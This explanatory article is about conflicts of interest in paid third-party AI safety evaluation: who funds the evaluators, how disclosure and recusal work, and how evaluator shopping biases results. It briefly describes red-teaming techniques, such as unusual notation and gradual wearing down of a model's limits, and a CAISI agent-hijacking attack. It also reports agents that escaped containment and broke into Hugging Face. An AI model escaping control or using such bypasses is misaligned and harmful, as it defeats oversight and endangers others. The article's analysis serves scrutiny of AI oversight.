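# Conflicts of interest in paid third-party AI safety evaluation, and the rules for disclosing them

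## What does it mean for a developer to buy its own safety evaluation?

In third-party AI safety evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI model test the model or check the company's safety practices. These companies, usually called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They also test their own models, and they bring in outsiders partly for knowledge they lack, such as how hard it is to grow a pathogen, and partly to have someone outside the company check for safety problems.

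Many outside evaluators are small nonprofits. The developer usually picks the evaluator, supplies the model and sets the timetable. It may also pay for the evaluation, and it may have a say over what the evaluator publishes. The relying parties are those who act on the result but had no part in the deal, such as regulators, business customers, insurers, investors and anyone who uses the model. If an evaluator needs the developer's money, goodwill or next contract, its findings may be softer than they should be, and relying parties will seldom be able to tell. A developer can "buy" an evaluation in this sense without paying money, because early access to an unreleased model is valuable to an evaluator.

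### Evaluation, red-teaming, monitoring and audit

In an evaluation, researchers give a model a set of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, in hacking or biology for example, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. For example, the nonprofit SecureBio tested the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* also uses the term for assessments of a company's safety protocols.

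Red-teaming is more hostile. The tester tries to make the system misbehave to expose its flaws, as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* explains. A chemist might ask for a forbidden recipe in an unusual notation to find out whether the model's safeguards still recognise the compound. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, mentions this technique along with long conversations that gradually wear down a model's limits.

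Monitoring means watching a model during training or use to catch problems as they arise. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, took on this kind of work at OpenAI in November 2026. Its main task there is to monitor and debug training runs, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

"Audit" is the loosest of these words. It is most useful when it means examining evidence that someone else produced to judge whether it supports the conclusion. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in California, did this when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and finds it odd that people conflate the two so often. He argues that they take different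 skills, and suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts relevant to a risk judgment, with the developer reporting the rest. If he is right, an auditor hired by a developer also depends on that developer for most of its evidence.

The terms first-party, second-party and third-party were used in product testing before they were applied to AI. In a first-party check, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party check, someone with a stake as a buyer or user does it, such as a bank that tries out a model before signing a contract. In a third-party check, the body doing it is neither maker nor user. In AI, "third-party" is now used more loosely for any organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its practices, paid or unpaid.

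The term "third-party assessment" covers several kinds of work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members use outsiders in three ways. An outsider may confirm the developer's own results by re-running tests or reviewing the reasoning. It may probe the model with methods of its own choosing, which the Forum calls robustness assessment. Or it may supplement the developer's staff by designing tests for internal use where the company lacks expertise or staff time, which is hard to distinguish from first-party work by a contractor. The Forum even allows internal assessors to do some of the open-ended probing if they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests. Readers of a launch announcement that mentions "third-party assessment" therefore can't tell which of these took place.

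### One evaluation from start to finish

The developer first decides whether to hire an evaluator, which one, for which risks and at what point before release. It has few to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. The evaluator can do little at this stage except decline the work. Parties who rely on the evaluation have no say in the choice of evaluator, though the evaluation's value depends on it.

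Next the two sides agree on which risks the evaluator will test, which version of the model it gets, which documents it may read and how long it has. For SecureBio's assessment of Astra, OpenAI agreed to five business days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, and then received only four business days. Anyone later reassured that outsiders tested Astra for biological risk is relying on four days of work, whether or not they know it.

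SecureBio's experience is common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, attributed the hurry to bargaining power, which he thinks lies entirely with the companies. Developers also have reasons to limit access. An evaluator may need a model with fewer safeguards than the public version, and a leak of training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be damaging. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, but the developer decides what they need.

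The developer and the evaluator also agree between themselves on payment, which may be money, credits for using models, or nothing beyond the access itself. The evaluator depends on the developer because it has salaries to pay and cannot do the work without the model.

The next stage, testing, is the only one the evaluator normally controls. It picks the methods and interprets the results, but only within the time and access it obtained. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure we learn much from the results beyond the specific settings of the test.

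The developer usually sees the draft before publication, but what it may do with the draft varies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI told Reuters that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from firms new to the work. Restrictions meant to protect trade secrets can also make it harder for readers to judge a model's risk, because the details a company most wants to keep private can be the ones readers need.

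Finally, the developer writes a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and reports on its testing and safeguards. The developer decides which outside results to cite and how to describe them, and NPR reports that details of how those results were reached can be scant. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, so readers can compare them with the card. The developer also decides whether to release the model. A hospital or insurer that later reads the card is relying on a series of decisions, most of which the developer made alone or with more bargaining power than the evaluator.

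### Conflict of interest, and two senses of independence

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that creates a risk of biased judgment, whether or not the judgment turns out to be biased. A judge whose brother is the defendant has a conflict even if she would have ruled fairly. Saying that an evaluator has a conflict is therefore not an accusation of wrongdoing.

When a developer pays for its own safety evaluation, the fee is the obvious source of conflicts of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also lists reliance on repeat contracts from one company, shares in that company, bonuses that rise with its financial performance, and the prospect of a job there later. Shares are a particular problem because many people qualified to assess AI models used to work for a developer, and they often cannot sell their stock for some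 time after leaving.

An evaluator can have several conflicts of interest even when developers don't pay it. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that working with unreleased models and using AI products without paying for all the computing power give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". It also works out of a research centre that hosts staff from AI companies, and some of the people on the project in question had close personal relationships with those staff.

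Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if it is free of undue influence, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would think so. An evaluator can have one without the other. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Sacks's complaint concerns appearance. It may be fair, and METR's findings may still be the same as those of an equally skilled evaluator without such ties. Conversely, an evaluator with no visible ties may tone down a report in the hope of being invited back.

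Appearance matters because those who rely on an evaluation cannot inspect the evaluator's motives and must judge it mostly by its ties. But a rule that banned all ties might leave nobody qualified to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems assurance firm Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

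### Disclosure, recusal, prohibition and a change of payer

People who agree that a conflict exists often disagree about what to do about it. One case helps distinguish their proposals. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic. Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by large firms. NPR reported that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict.

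Disclosure would mean telling readers about the other business. Accenture would still do the evaluation, Anthropic would still pay for it, and readers would have to decide how much to discount the findings.

Recusal means keeping people with a conflict of interest off the work it could affect. Accenture would keep the contract, but nobody who sells or installs Anthropic's products would work on the evaluation. Recusal suits personal ties, such as friendships or shares, better than ties that belong to the whole firm, because every employee has some interest in the firm's revenue. It is also easy to confuse with disclosure. METR disclosed the close relationships on its project without recusing the people who had them. Under its more recent conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs the skills a project needs against the potential for bias, which presumably means recusal only in some cases.

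A prohibition disqualifies evaluators that have certain ties to the developer. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on embedded evaluators. They asked that no such organisation be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture fails that test if its work promoting Anthropic's tools counts as significant, however openly it discloses that work. Anthropic itself has proposed a rule of this type. Under its proposed regulatory framework, as described by The Decoder, large developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, presumably apart from the fee.

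Someone other than the developer could pay for the evaluation, such as a government or a fund to which many companies contribute. Anthropic says it wants this in the long term. The developer could then no longer reward or punish the evaluator through the fee, but any other influence it has would remain. If a government paid Accenture to evaluate Anthropic, Accenture would still have its other Anthropic business to protect. The developer might also still choose the evaluator. Anthropic's framework addresses that separately, with a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers, so that a company cannot choose the most lenient one.

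These distinctions clarify much of the argument over METR. "We take no money from the companies" is a good answer to critics who want someone other than the developer to pay, but it doesn't address concerns about friendships and shared offices.

### The pledges of September 2026

Until the summer of 2026, this issue concerned only specialists. CNBC (2026) wrote that outside evaluation had been a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry two months earlier. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped containment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to write a post-mortem. METR says it accepted no payment for the work. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents.

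On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed his company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. This is a much bigger job than testing a model for a few days just before release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

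Amodei pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The comparison works better for access than for independence, because a bank supervisor answers to the state, whereas Anthropic chose Accenture itself. In its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and Accenture still each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

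Experts, analysts and former government evaluators also questioned the developers' motives. They told reporters for Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and setting the terms of their own oversight shortly before expected stock market listings. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, which is compatible with the critics' claim. Investors will now also rely on these evaluations, which gives developers another reason to want favourable ones.

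By the end of September the White House had added a voluntary accord that encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The main dispute in the negotiations was over who would control publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

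It was also unclear who inside a developer was allowed to speak to an evaluator, and about what. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive company information, and disputed that it was discouraging contact with outsiders.

Funding, like access and reporting, was unsettled. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, and is in talks with METR about a trial of embedded evaluation that METR would fund itself. The two outside evaluators may therefore do much the same job inside Anthropic, although Anthropic would pay only Accenture.

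## Who pays the outside evaluators, and in what form?

Developers run most of the evaluations in their system cards themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), matches every evaluation that developers cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, so outsiders ran about 166, or slightly more than two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

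The researchers also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the evaluators' funding. Some clustering would appear even if funders chose evaluators at random, but the actual funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

Comparison with chance is a fairly weak test, because funders have different budgets and interests, and a foundation that worries about AI will naturally support several organisations that study its risks. The comparison doesn't show whether AI evaluation has unusually few funders for a young field, or whether the concentration affects anyone's findings. It does suggest that an evaluator who loses one large funder has few others to turn to.

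The researchers could see only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so their count of evaluators with developer money is probably a minimum. Funding would be less concentrated than they found if there were many small undisclosed donors, and more concentrated if the familiar funders had made undisclosed grants. The 68% figure leaves out any outside test that a developer chose not to cite. It is also a share of the number of evaluations, which is a poor guide to the effort behind them.

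### Fees and commissions

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company pays outside evaluators. OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, though some decline because of their organisation's philosophy. It may pay them directly or cover some of the cost of using its models, for example with API credits, which are allowances for running a company's models through its programming interface. OpenAI says it offers compensation to all assessors because it wants the field to be well funded, and that no payment depends on the results.

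That last commitment from OpenAI rules out contingent fees, such as a bonus for a clean report, but a developer who dislikes a report can still hire someone else next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that pay was only part of the problem, and that an auditor also has to ask whether clients will stop hiring it after an unfavourable report.

OpenAI did not say which assessors accept payment or how much they receive, and the assessors may not be free to say so either. In sample clauses OpenAI published from its contracts, confidential information includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement", so an evaluator bound by that clause would presumably need OpenAI's permission to publish its fee. Readers may therefore not know whether OpenAI paid for a particular report, even if they know that it offers to pay all its assessors.

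Some organisations do paid work for companies alongside research for the public. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and builds tests of what models can do, explains its terms in *Support us*. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid accidentally subsidising its partners. It puts any profit into its mission, mainly its public research. It has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

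A developer can also pay for the test itself. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability. OpenAI owns those questions and has them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI holds back. FrontierMath is not a safety evaluation, but a developer could commission a safety test on the same terms. A developer that has the answers to a test could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. The 50 withheld questions help detect this, because a model that had learned the other answers should do worse on them.

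### Credits and free access

Several evaluators refuse cash from developers but accept free use of their models. One is AVERI, which works on auditing AI developers. When asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for an audit, AVERI's Miles Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that he also pointed to AVERI's policy of refusing cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. AVERI accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

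METR has a similar arrangement, and says it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and companies usually charge by the token.

Whether free tokens create a conflict depends on how the evaluator uses them. If METR uses them to test the donor's own model, they only cover a cost of the test. But in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder said that several developers also gave METR ongoing free access for research when it wasn't evaluating their models, and cited this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. Free research access works much like a grant, because if a developer withdrew it, METR would have to pay for the tokens or do less research. METR doesn't put a dollar value on the tokens, so outsiders can't compare them with its donations.

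### Donations, investors and governments

METR is funded mainly by donations. CNBC reports that in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR says its first large institutional funding came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, the European Union body that oversees AI models.

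Donations free an evaluator from having to please a client, but Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for a field that has to grow. They propose that developers pay into a common fund instead. elizabethbarnes said that fundraising partly limited METR's hiring, given how fast AI companies were raising pay. Developers therefore affect METR's budget without contributing to it, because METR competes with them for staff.

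Evaluators can also raise money from equity investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC. It had grown from eight employees to about 30 that year. Investors in such a company own a share of its future profits, so it needs repeat customers. Whether this creates a conflict of interest depends on who the customers are, because a developer may want a flattering evaluation, while a bank choosing between two models wants an accurate comparison.

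An evaluator can also be an investor. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It therefore gains if the industry does well, but the diversification gives it little reason to favour one developer over another.

Governments also pay for some evaluation, mainly through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but it then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer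 the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

A government evaluator doesn't need OpenAI's money to pay its staff. But the agreements are voluntary, so OpenAI can presumably stop cooperating. Governments may also want their AI industries to succeed. OpenAI lists wider adoption of AI among the benefits of this work.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the company controls the terms whether it pays the evaluator or only gives it access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a more demanding goal, that an evaluator's access and finances should both be secure regardless of what it finds. Donations to METR help with its finances, but no donor can guarantee it access to an unreleased model.

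### Seven evaluators compared

In November 2026 OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They come from METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or work against their developers. Somebody has to pay the considerable costs of this work. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, or two years of one person's time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, with staff on site for six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

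If OpenAI still follows its 2025 policy, it offered compensation to all four organizations. METR refuses company money, so it presumably declined, but outsiders can't tell from the policy alone what the other three did. The importance of a payment would also depend on who received it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, so a fee for that work would be much like any contractor's fee. A fee to Apollo Research would matter more, because the public is meant to learn from its reports whether OpenAI's models might work against the company.

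The table compares these four with three other evaluators.

| Evaluator | Type of organisation | Money and other support | What it makes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations, a small European AI Office contract and free tokens from developers; no pay for evaluations | Names many of its donors, without amounts; publishes a conflict-of-interest policy |
| Apollo Research | Private evaluator | OpenAI's general offer of compensation | Has OpenAI's agreement that it can explain the conditions and limits of its current work there |
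| Transluce | Research organisation | OpenAI's general offer of compensation | Publishes an independence and transparency policy |
| Irregular | Private evaluator | OpenAI's general offer of compensation | Published its assessment of GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed it |
| Vals AI | For-profit company | $40 million funding round in August 2026 | Announced the funding round |
| Goodfire | Company | OpenAI's general offer of compensation | Will publish findings from its work at OpenAI |
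| UK AISI | Government body | Public money | Appears among METR's named funders |

OpenAI's offer appears four times in the table, and an offer is weaker evidence than a payment. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's statement whether Irregular, for example, earned a fee for assessing GPT-5.

METR discloses more about its funding than the table records for most other evaluators, but its donor list omits amounts. Readers therefore can't tell whether its largest donor provides 5% or 50% of its budget. The share matters because an evaluator with one dominant donor may be less able to risk annoying that donor than an evaluator with a hundred equal donors would be to risk annoying any one of them.

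UK AISI evaluates models and also funds METR, another evaluator. That isn't improper, but it makes the two organisations less separate than they look when a system card cites both. If they reach the same conclusion about a model, a reader might want to know about the funding.

### Does donated money remove the conflict?

Funding evaluators through donations removes one conflict of interest, because the developer cannot punish them by withholding a fee. Critics argue that much of this money comes from people with an interest in the developers' success.

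*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) responds to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, that called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The paper maps ties between AI companies, wealthy donors, charities and the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. Staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of giving that do the most good and has long funded work on the dangers of AI.

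Bak-Coleman's main example of staff movement is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Guidelight's own biography of Hedley, which Bak-Coleman quotes, lists earlier jobs as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and as head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that advises donors. METR, another evaluator, names Longview's pooled funds among its supporters. Longview therefore connects the two evaluators, but this is hardly evidence that anyone softened a report.

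Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that anyone did. His argument is about how the arrangement looks to outsiders. He uses METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable person with no link to METR would have materially less trust in an assessment after reading the full details of its staff's potential conflicts. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and "Cleaner Futures" as the evaluator, and he doubts that putting a charity in the middle would reassure many people.

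The comparison with BP is effective, but most people will assume from it that the company itself pays the evaluator. In the pattern Bak-Coleman describes, the money comes from an investor in the company, and a charity often decides where it goes. Each tie on his map also needs checking. He says that the map is not exhaustive, that he used AI extensively to build the graphic, and that he wants readers to report errors. Some donors don't fit the pattern, such as UK AISI, which gives money to METR as a government body, not as an investor in AI companies.

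A donor who owns shares in an AI developer also has less control over an evaluator than a client does. To soften a critical report, she would have to learn of it before publication, object, and convince the evaluator that its next grant was at risk. If a charity distributes her money, she would also need the charity's help. A client usually sees the draft anyway, and everyone involved knows who will decide on the next contract. The donor also bears only part of any loss the report causes, in proportion to her shares, while the developer bears the damage to its own business.

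This reply is partly right, but donors can have influence without asking for anything. An evaluator's director may avoid work that would upset a major supporter. A donor's shares may also be worth far more than any evaluation fee, so she could have a strong motive to influence the evaluator even if she has little power to do so. The reply works best for an evaluator with many unconnected donors, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* provides some evidence that the field's funding is concentrated. If most evaluators rely on the same few foundations, a director who loses one of them may have trouble replacing it.

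Existing rules on donors don't fully address this concern. METR used to accept donations from individual employees of AI developers, subject to limits that, elizabethbarnes wrote, excluded senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of METR's funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. But neither that rule as stated nor AVERI's refusal of cash from companies and their executives mentions investors who work elsewhere, and those investors are central to Bak-Coleman's argument.

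It is also unclear whether donors would want reassuring or alarming reports. A donor who owns shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring ones, because bad news could lower the value of her shares. A donor who gives because she fears that AI could kill a lot of people might prefer alarming ones, which would confirm that she was right to give. The same donor can have both motives, in which case a sceptical reader can't tell whether to suspect leniency or undue alarm, whereas a fee from a developer gives the reader reason to suspect leniency.

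Staff ties are harder to deal with than donations, because they exist no matter who pays. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period is usually a required gap between two jobs that could conflict. A much stricter rule would exclude everyone who has ever had ties to a developer, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says such a blanket exclusion is probably "both impractical and undesirable".

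One recent case gives some evidence of how an evaluator that relies on donations behaves. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, METR published a study, for which it took no compensation, of how fast the company was improving its models. NDTV reports that METR's researchers studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

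The first finding isn't clearly bad for Anthropic, since investors may like a company whose products improve quickly. The second is harder to explain as a favour, because METR told the public that Anthropic's account of its own risks was incomplete. One report isn't enough to show that donations make evaluators independent, but it is some evidence that METR will publish findings a developer doesn't like.

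Anthropic still influenced what readers learned. Its redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions also made it harder for others to check METR's work. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That may be a good reason. Either way, Anthropic could impose these limits without paying METR.

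## How can an evaluator's dependence on a developer bias the result?

Dependence on a developer can bias an evaluation at several steps, sometimes without anyone deciding to be lenient. The developer can hire an evaluator with undemanding methods, the evaluator can skip a test that might displease the developer, and a researcher can interpret an ambiguous result in the developer's favor. The report can therefore mislead even if every statement in it is true.

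### Choosing the evaluator and the scope

Bias can enter before testing starts, when the developer chooses the evaluator. One evaluator may spend weeks trying to break a model's safeguards, while another runs a fixed set of questions and reports the score. A developer that knows this can hire the less demanding evaluator without having to ask for lenient treatment. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key flaw in American proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would check developers against safety outcomes set by government. Under these proposals, developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them.

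The next step, agreeing the scope, can bias the result just as much. Suppose a developer lets an evaluator test only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on. The evaluator can learn how well the safeguards work, but not how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors also test versions without safeguards. A hurried reader could mistake even an accurate report on the public version for an assessment of the whole model.

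A narrow scope also leaves gaps in what the evaluator knows. Buck points out that if the evaluator fills them with its best guess, a developer whose practices are worse than the guess gains by staying silent. If it assumes the worst, the developer can dismiss the rating as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers on safety, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible.

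### Jobs, shares, friendships and unconscious bias

During testing, the evaluator's staff make many small decisions, such as which odd results to investigate and when to stop. A researcher who hopes to work for the developer next year may not want to press its engineers for a week about a result that will probably turn out to be nothing. The same hope could also make the researcher search harder for flaws, since finding a serious one is a good way to impress a future employer. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the field is so small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

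An evaluator that owns shares in the developer has a reason to favour it in the same decisions, and again when writing its conclusions, because a bad report could make the shares less valuable. Evidence from credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, suggests that even indirect shareholdings matter. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examines two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Compared with its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's gave more favourable ratings to the bonds of companies in which these two had important investments. The difference grew with the size and duration of the investment.

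Donors who own shares in AI companies seem to raise a similar concern, but most have much less power over an evaluator than an investor holding much of a 25% stake in Moody's has over Moody's. For an evaluator's own staff, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that nobody who leads an audit directly hold shares in the audited company, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

Personal ties mainly affect how the evaluator interprets its findings. When a test gives a worrying result, the developer's engineers usually have an explanation, and the evaluator will find it more convincing if it comes from a friend. Embedded assessors are especially exposed to this bias. Replacing them regularly would help, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that newcomers then have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Friendly relations can also help the evaluation, because engineers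 may tell an evaluator they trust about undocumented problems.

Unconscious bias can affect every step that involves judgment. For example, an evaluator might rerun a test after an alarming result to rule out a mistake, which is good practice, but accept a reassuring result without rerunning the test. An evaluator that does this every time will remove the errors that made the model look dangerous and keep the errors that made it look safe. A rule against dishonesty wouldn't catch this, because the evaluator hasn't tried to mislead anyone.

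### Repeat work and future access

The hope of repeat work acts mostly at the end, when the evaluator decides how to word its findings. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, argue that evaluators who need continuing demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. A simple inequality shows when that incentive is strong enough to matter. An evaluator gains from softening a finding when

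(p_f − p_u) × V > q × L

where p_f is the chance that the developer renews the contract after a favourable report, p_u is the chance after an unfavourable one, and V is the value of renewal to the evaluator. On the right, q is the chance that someone exposes the softened finding, and L is what the evaluator loses if that happens.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of having its contract renewed after a favourable report and a 60% chance after an unfavourable one, and renewal is worth $2 million. Softening an unfavourable report into a favourable one then gains the evaluator 0.3 × $2 million, or $0.6 million, on average. If exposure would cost it $5 million, softening the report is profitable on average when the chance of exposure is below 12%.

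Disclosure changes only the right-hand side. Announcing that the developer pays the evaluator doesn't change the contract's value or the developer's likelihood of renewing it. But readers who know about the payment may check the report more carefully, which raises q, or punish the evaluator more severely if they catch it, which raises L. In the illustration, with L unchanged, disclosure would have to raise q from 10% to more than 12% to change the evaluator's choice. Disclosure would have no effect if readers couldn't check the finding, or if they read the disclosure but didn't change their behavior. Researchers have tested the second possibility in experiments.

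The inequality describes an evaluator that cares only about money, and many people in this field took the job because they worry about AI. But the market can favour leniency even if no evaluator makes this calculation. Suppose ten evaluators always report favourably and ten always report unfavourably, with the same chances of renewal as before. After three rounds of renewal, about seven of the lenient evaluators and two of the strict ones would still have their contracts, even though none of them had changed how they report.

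The pressure also depends on how much of the evaluator's income one client provides. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A single client could easily exceed that share of an AI evaluator's fees, because there are so few frontier developers. If an evaluator's only clients were six developers paying equal fees, each would supply about 17%.

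An evaluator that refuses fees can still have a large V, because renewal may mean access to the next model. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. These risks can affect an evaluation before the evaluator writes anything, because it may avoid a test that the developer would dislike.

An evaluator may adjust a report to keep developers willing to take part. For example, METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, but that it stood by its conclusions. Buck's reason for avoiding comparisons is that they give developers more to lose by sharing information. METR may have learned more this way, but its report is less helpful to a reader who wants to know which company is most careful. One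 reader commented that, according to a footnote in the report, METR had also refrained from unflattering claims to preserve working relationships, though this is the reader's paraphrase and METR might describe it differently.

Some organisations have less to lose, so their V is small. Buck says that Redwood, for example, doesn't depend heavily on official relationships with developers, and that being blackballed would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

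### Evaluator shopping with honest evaluators

Evaluator shopping, in which a developer picks the most favourable of several evaluators or reports, can mislead readers even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. A developer with an unsafe model consults three evaluators, whose results are independent, and publishes one passing report if it gets any. The chance that all three fail the model is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the developer gets at least one passing report 48.8% of the time.

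If a developer consults three evaluators and publishes only a pass from one of them, readers won't know about the other two evaluations. Suppose that half of all models are unsafe, and that each evaluator independently passes 20% of unsafe models and fails 20% of safe ones. If every developer consulted one evaluator, 20% of the models with a published pass would be unsafe. If every developer consulted three and published only the best result, about 33% would be, even though the evaluators were just as accurate.

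These figures are for evaluators whose mistakes are independent. If all three use the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the developer gains less from consulting several.

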